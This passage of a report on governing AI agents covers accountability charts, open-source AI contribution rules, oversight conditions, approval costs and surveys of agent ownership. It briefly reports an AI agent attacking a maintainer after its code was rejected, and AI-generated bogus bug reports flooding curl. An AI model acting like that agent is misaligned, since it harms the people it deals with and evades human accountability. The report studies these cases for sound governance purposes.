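| Responsible | Customer service team | Whether a clerk or the agent sent the money |
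| Accountable | Shop's manager | Whether she answers to customers, or only for getting the work done |
| Consulted | Fraud specialist | Whether his objection can stop the launch |
| Informed | Operations director | Whether he accepted the possible loss or just received an email |

The company could fix the chart by adding "accept the remaining risk" as a separate task and making the director accountable for it. It would still need somewhere to record the size of the loss, the conditions and the expiry date. The chart remains useful for work that the action record doesn't cover, such as building and testing the agent.

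### Signing for code that AI helped to write

Open-source software projects face this problem in public, because strangers send them code and volunteers decide whether to use it. Manita and Amari compared the AI rules of six organisations, including Matplotlib, SymPy and LLVM, which makes tools for building compilers. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has its own AI rule but was not part of the comparison.

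| Project | Must contributors disclose AI help? | Who answers for the code? | May an agent contribute on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM | Yes, with an "Assisted-by" label | The contributor, who must have read it and be able to answer questions | No |
| Matplotlib | In some cases | The contributor, who must understand it and explain why it is right | No; the project may ban offenders or report them to GitHub |
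| SymPy | Yes | The contributor, who must understand and defend it | The policy did not cover this as of 7 May 2026 |
| Linux kernel | The documentation asks for an "Assisted-by" label naming the model | The person who signs off | An agent may not sign off |

Linux contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel's guidance on AI assistants reserves this line for humans, because only a person can legally certify this. The human submitter must also review the AI's code and take full responsibility for it. Maintainers who pass the code on add their own lines, so the final commit names the successive people who can be questioned about it.

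The AI label helps to identify the Actor, the signature identifies an Accountable party, and the maintainer who accepts the code is the Authoriser. The Risk-acceptor is harder to identify. Open-source software is normally licensed "as is", which leaves the risk with whoever installs it. A company that builds the code into its own product must therefore make its own decision about that risk.

LLVM's rule is a better test of understanding than a signature, because a reviewer can ask the contributor why a line is there. Manita and Amari interpret the rule as requiring contributors to answer without the AI's help, and consider it stricter than the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight. The requirement to answer unaided would be hard to enforce in written reviews, though, because a contributor could paste each question into a chatbot.

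These rules work less well when no human contributor exists. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh also sent code to SymPy, only weeks after the project had adopted its policy. A member of SymPy's mailing list pointed out that "in the agent case no human will be held accountable for what it's doing". Manita, one of the paper's two authors, proposed an amendment the next day. The project closed the proposal without adopting it, and the question was still open on 7 May. Of the six organisations, only LLVM and Matplotlib had rules for agents acting alone.

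Matplotlib's ban gave Shambaugh a clear reason to close the agent's request, but it left him with nobody to hold to account for the attack that followed. Although a project can refuse code that nobody will take responsibility for, its contribution rules have little effect on what an agent publishes elsewhere.

### When the named person cannot intervene

A company could complete every field of the action record and still create a scapegoat. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that poor oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. The operators in Elish's cases were in this position, and senior staff can be too. In an IBM (2026) survey of 2,000 technology executives, two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers said their companies hold them accountable for AI systems they do not fully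 control.

Gaube and colleagues draw on psychology, law and computing to describe what effective oversight requires. An organisation must explicitly assign the job to someone and train her for it. She must understand the system well enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to correct it. She also needs time, resources and a clear division of work with colleagues. The company could use the following questions to test whether these conditions hold for the clerk who checks refunds.

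- Does the screen show her the customer's original message, or only the agent's summary?
- Can she reject or stop a payment before the money leaves?
- How many claims must she check in an hour, and what happens to her if she falls behind?
- Does she know the returns policy and the agent's usual mistakes?
- Has she ever stopped the agent, and did her manager support her?

If the answers are poor, the company should change the job or restrict the agent before naming her in the record. Gaube and colleagues also recommend more than one layer of oversight. The clerk can correct individual refunds, but someone else must look for patterns over weeks and be able to change the system. A compliance officer may also need to enforce legal duties. Their paper offers a framework developed by experts, so its conditions still need testing in workplaces.

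More approvals do not necessarily make the process safer. Suppose a clerk takes two minutes to check a refund and costs the company $25 an hour. Checking all 20,000 refunds would take 667 hours and cost about $16,700 a month, to prevent ordinary errors worth $8,000. If the agent refers only the 600 most doubtful claims and the clerk spends ten minutes on each, the work takes 100 hours and costs $2,500. The daily cap and the card check protect against larger faults without taking up the clerk's time.

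Yet approval of every step seems to be common. In Oliver Wyman's *Why change your IT operating model now for agentic AI?*, 70% of chief information officers required it. IMDA considers constant oversight of all agent work impractical at scale and recommends approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. Its examples of irreversible actions include payments, so the kettle company would need a good reason to let small refunds through without approval. The cost calculation and the limits in the payment system might provide one.

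Open-source maintainers have had to deal with submissions that take more work to check than to produce. The volunteers behind curl, a tool for transferring data, ended their paid programme for reporting security flaws in February 2026. Manita and Amari report that submissions had reached about eight times the normal rate, and that none of the AI-generated reports proved genuine, compared with more than 15% of reports in the past. None of the six policies they studied limits how much a contributor can send.

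IMDA suggests measuring how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. If a reviewer approves everything in three seconds, she may have stopped reading, or the agent may rarely be wrong. Planting a few false claims in her queue, as in Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, would show whether she is still reading. The company should tell reviewers about the planted claims and use the results to improve the job, or the test will become another way to blame them.

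### One-person firms and several companies

The shopkeeper who works alone cannot divide the roles among colleagues, but she can separate some decisions in time, for example by waiting a day before raising the agent's limit. Her bank can enforce a daily maximum and alert her to large payments, and a bookkeeper can compare refunds with returned goods each month. Her action record may fit on half a page. Its main use is to make her write down, before she connects the agent to her account, the largest loss she could survive.

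Large companies have a different problem, because their agents depend on outsiders. IMDA advises organisations to set out each party's obligations in contracts and to ask suppliers for features such as a separate identity for each agent and logs of its actions. If a supplier cannot provide these, the organisation should consider another product or give the agent less to do. MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, by default confines each agent in a supplier's software to that supplier's own system, because its behaviour in other systems may be untested.

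When the refund agent sends a request to the payment company, each company needs its own record, and both should store the same transaction reference number. The contract should state how quickly each must hand over its logs and who can halt payments at night. Otherwise, even if the kettle company's record correctly names the Accountable party, she may have to wait weeks for the evidence she needs.

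A contract doesn't help when an agent enters the system of a company that has no relationship with the agent's owner. The victim then needs a way to reach someone with the power to stop the agent, and the owner needs a way to reach the victim. OpenAI's warning to Services Australia, for example, sat unread for more than a day in an inbox for tips from the public. An organisation that runs agents on the internet should publish an emergency contact and rehearse how it will respond when someone uses it.

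### How many organisations do this

The available figures come from surveys, mostly by companies that sell software or advice, and they depend on what respondents chose to report. The Executive Brief's *42% of leaders hide AI use* gives the most direct figures on ownership, from research by the software company Ivanti. In that research, 85% of IT professionals believed every agent had a named owner, but only 42% thought ownership was clear. This suggests that organisations find it easier to list an owner for each agent than to agree on what that owner must do.

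Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) describes a January survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Only 15% said their organisations used no agents in live systems. Responsibility for how agents log in and what they can reach was fragmented. In Oliver Wyman's survey, 10% of chief information officers could, when asked, describe the core governance information for every agent in use. That question comes closer to testing whether the records exist, though it is not an audit.

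Figures for governance more broadly are also low. In a 2025 survey, Gartner (2025) found that 13% of respondents strongly agreed that they had the right structures to manage agents. Deloitte found that 21% of 3,235 business and technology leaders reported a mature governance model for agents. The questions and samples differ, so the figures do not show that practice improved between the two surveys.

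None of these surveys shows that action records or named owners reduce harm. Rallies' *IBM Study* comes nearest, reporting that organisations that build control into their AI systems have 25% fewer incidents. This is a correlation, and well-run companies may have both better controls and fewer incidents for other reasons. Companies with poor records may also miss some of their incidents, which would understate the difference. A fairer test would introduce action records in some departments before others, then compare their losses and how quickly they answered complaints.
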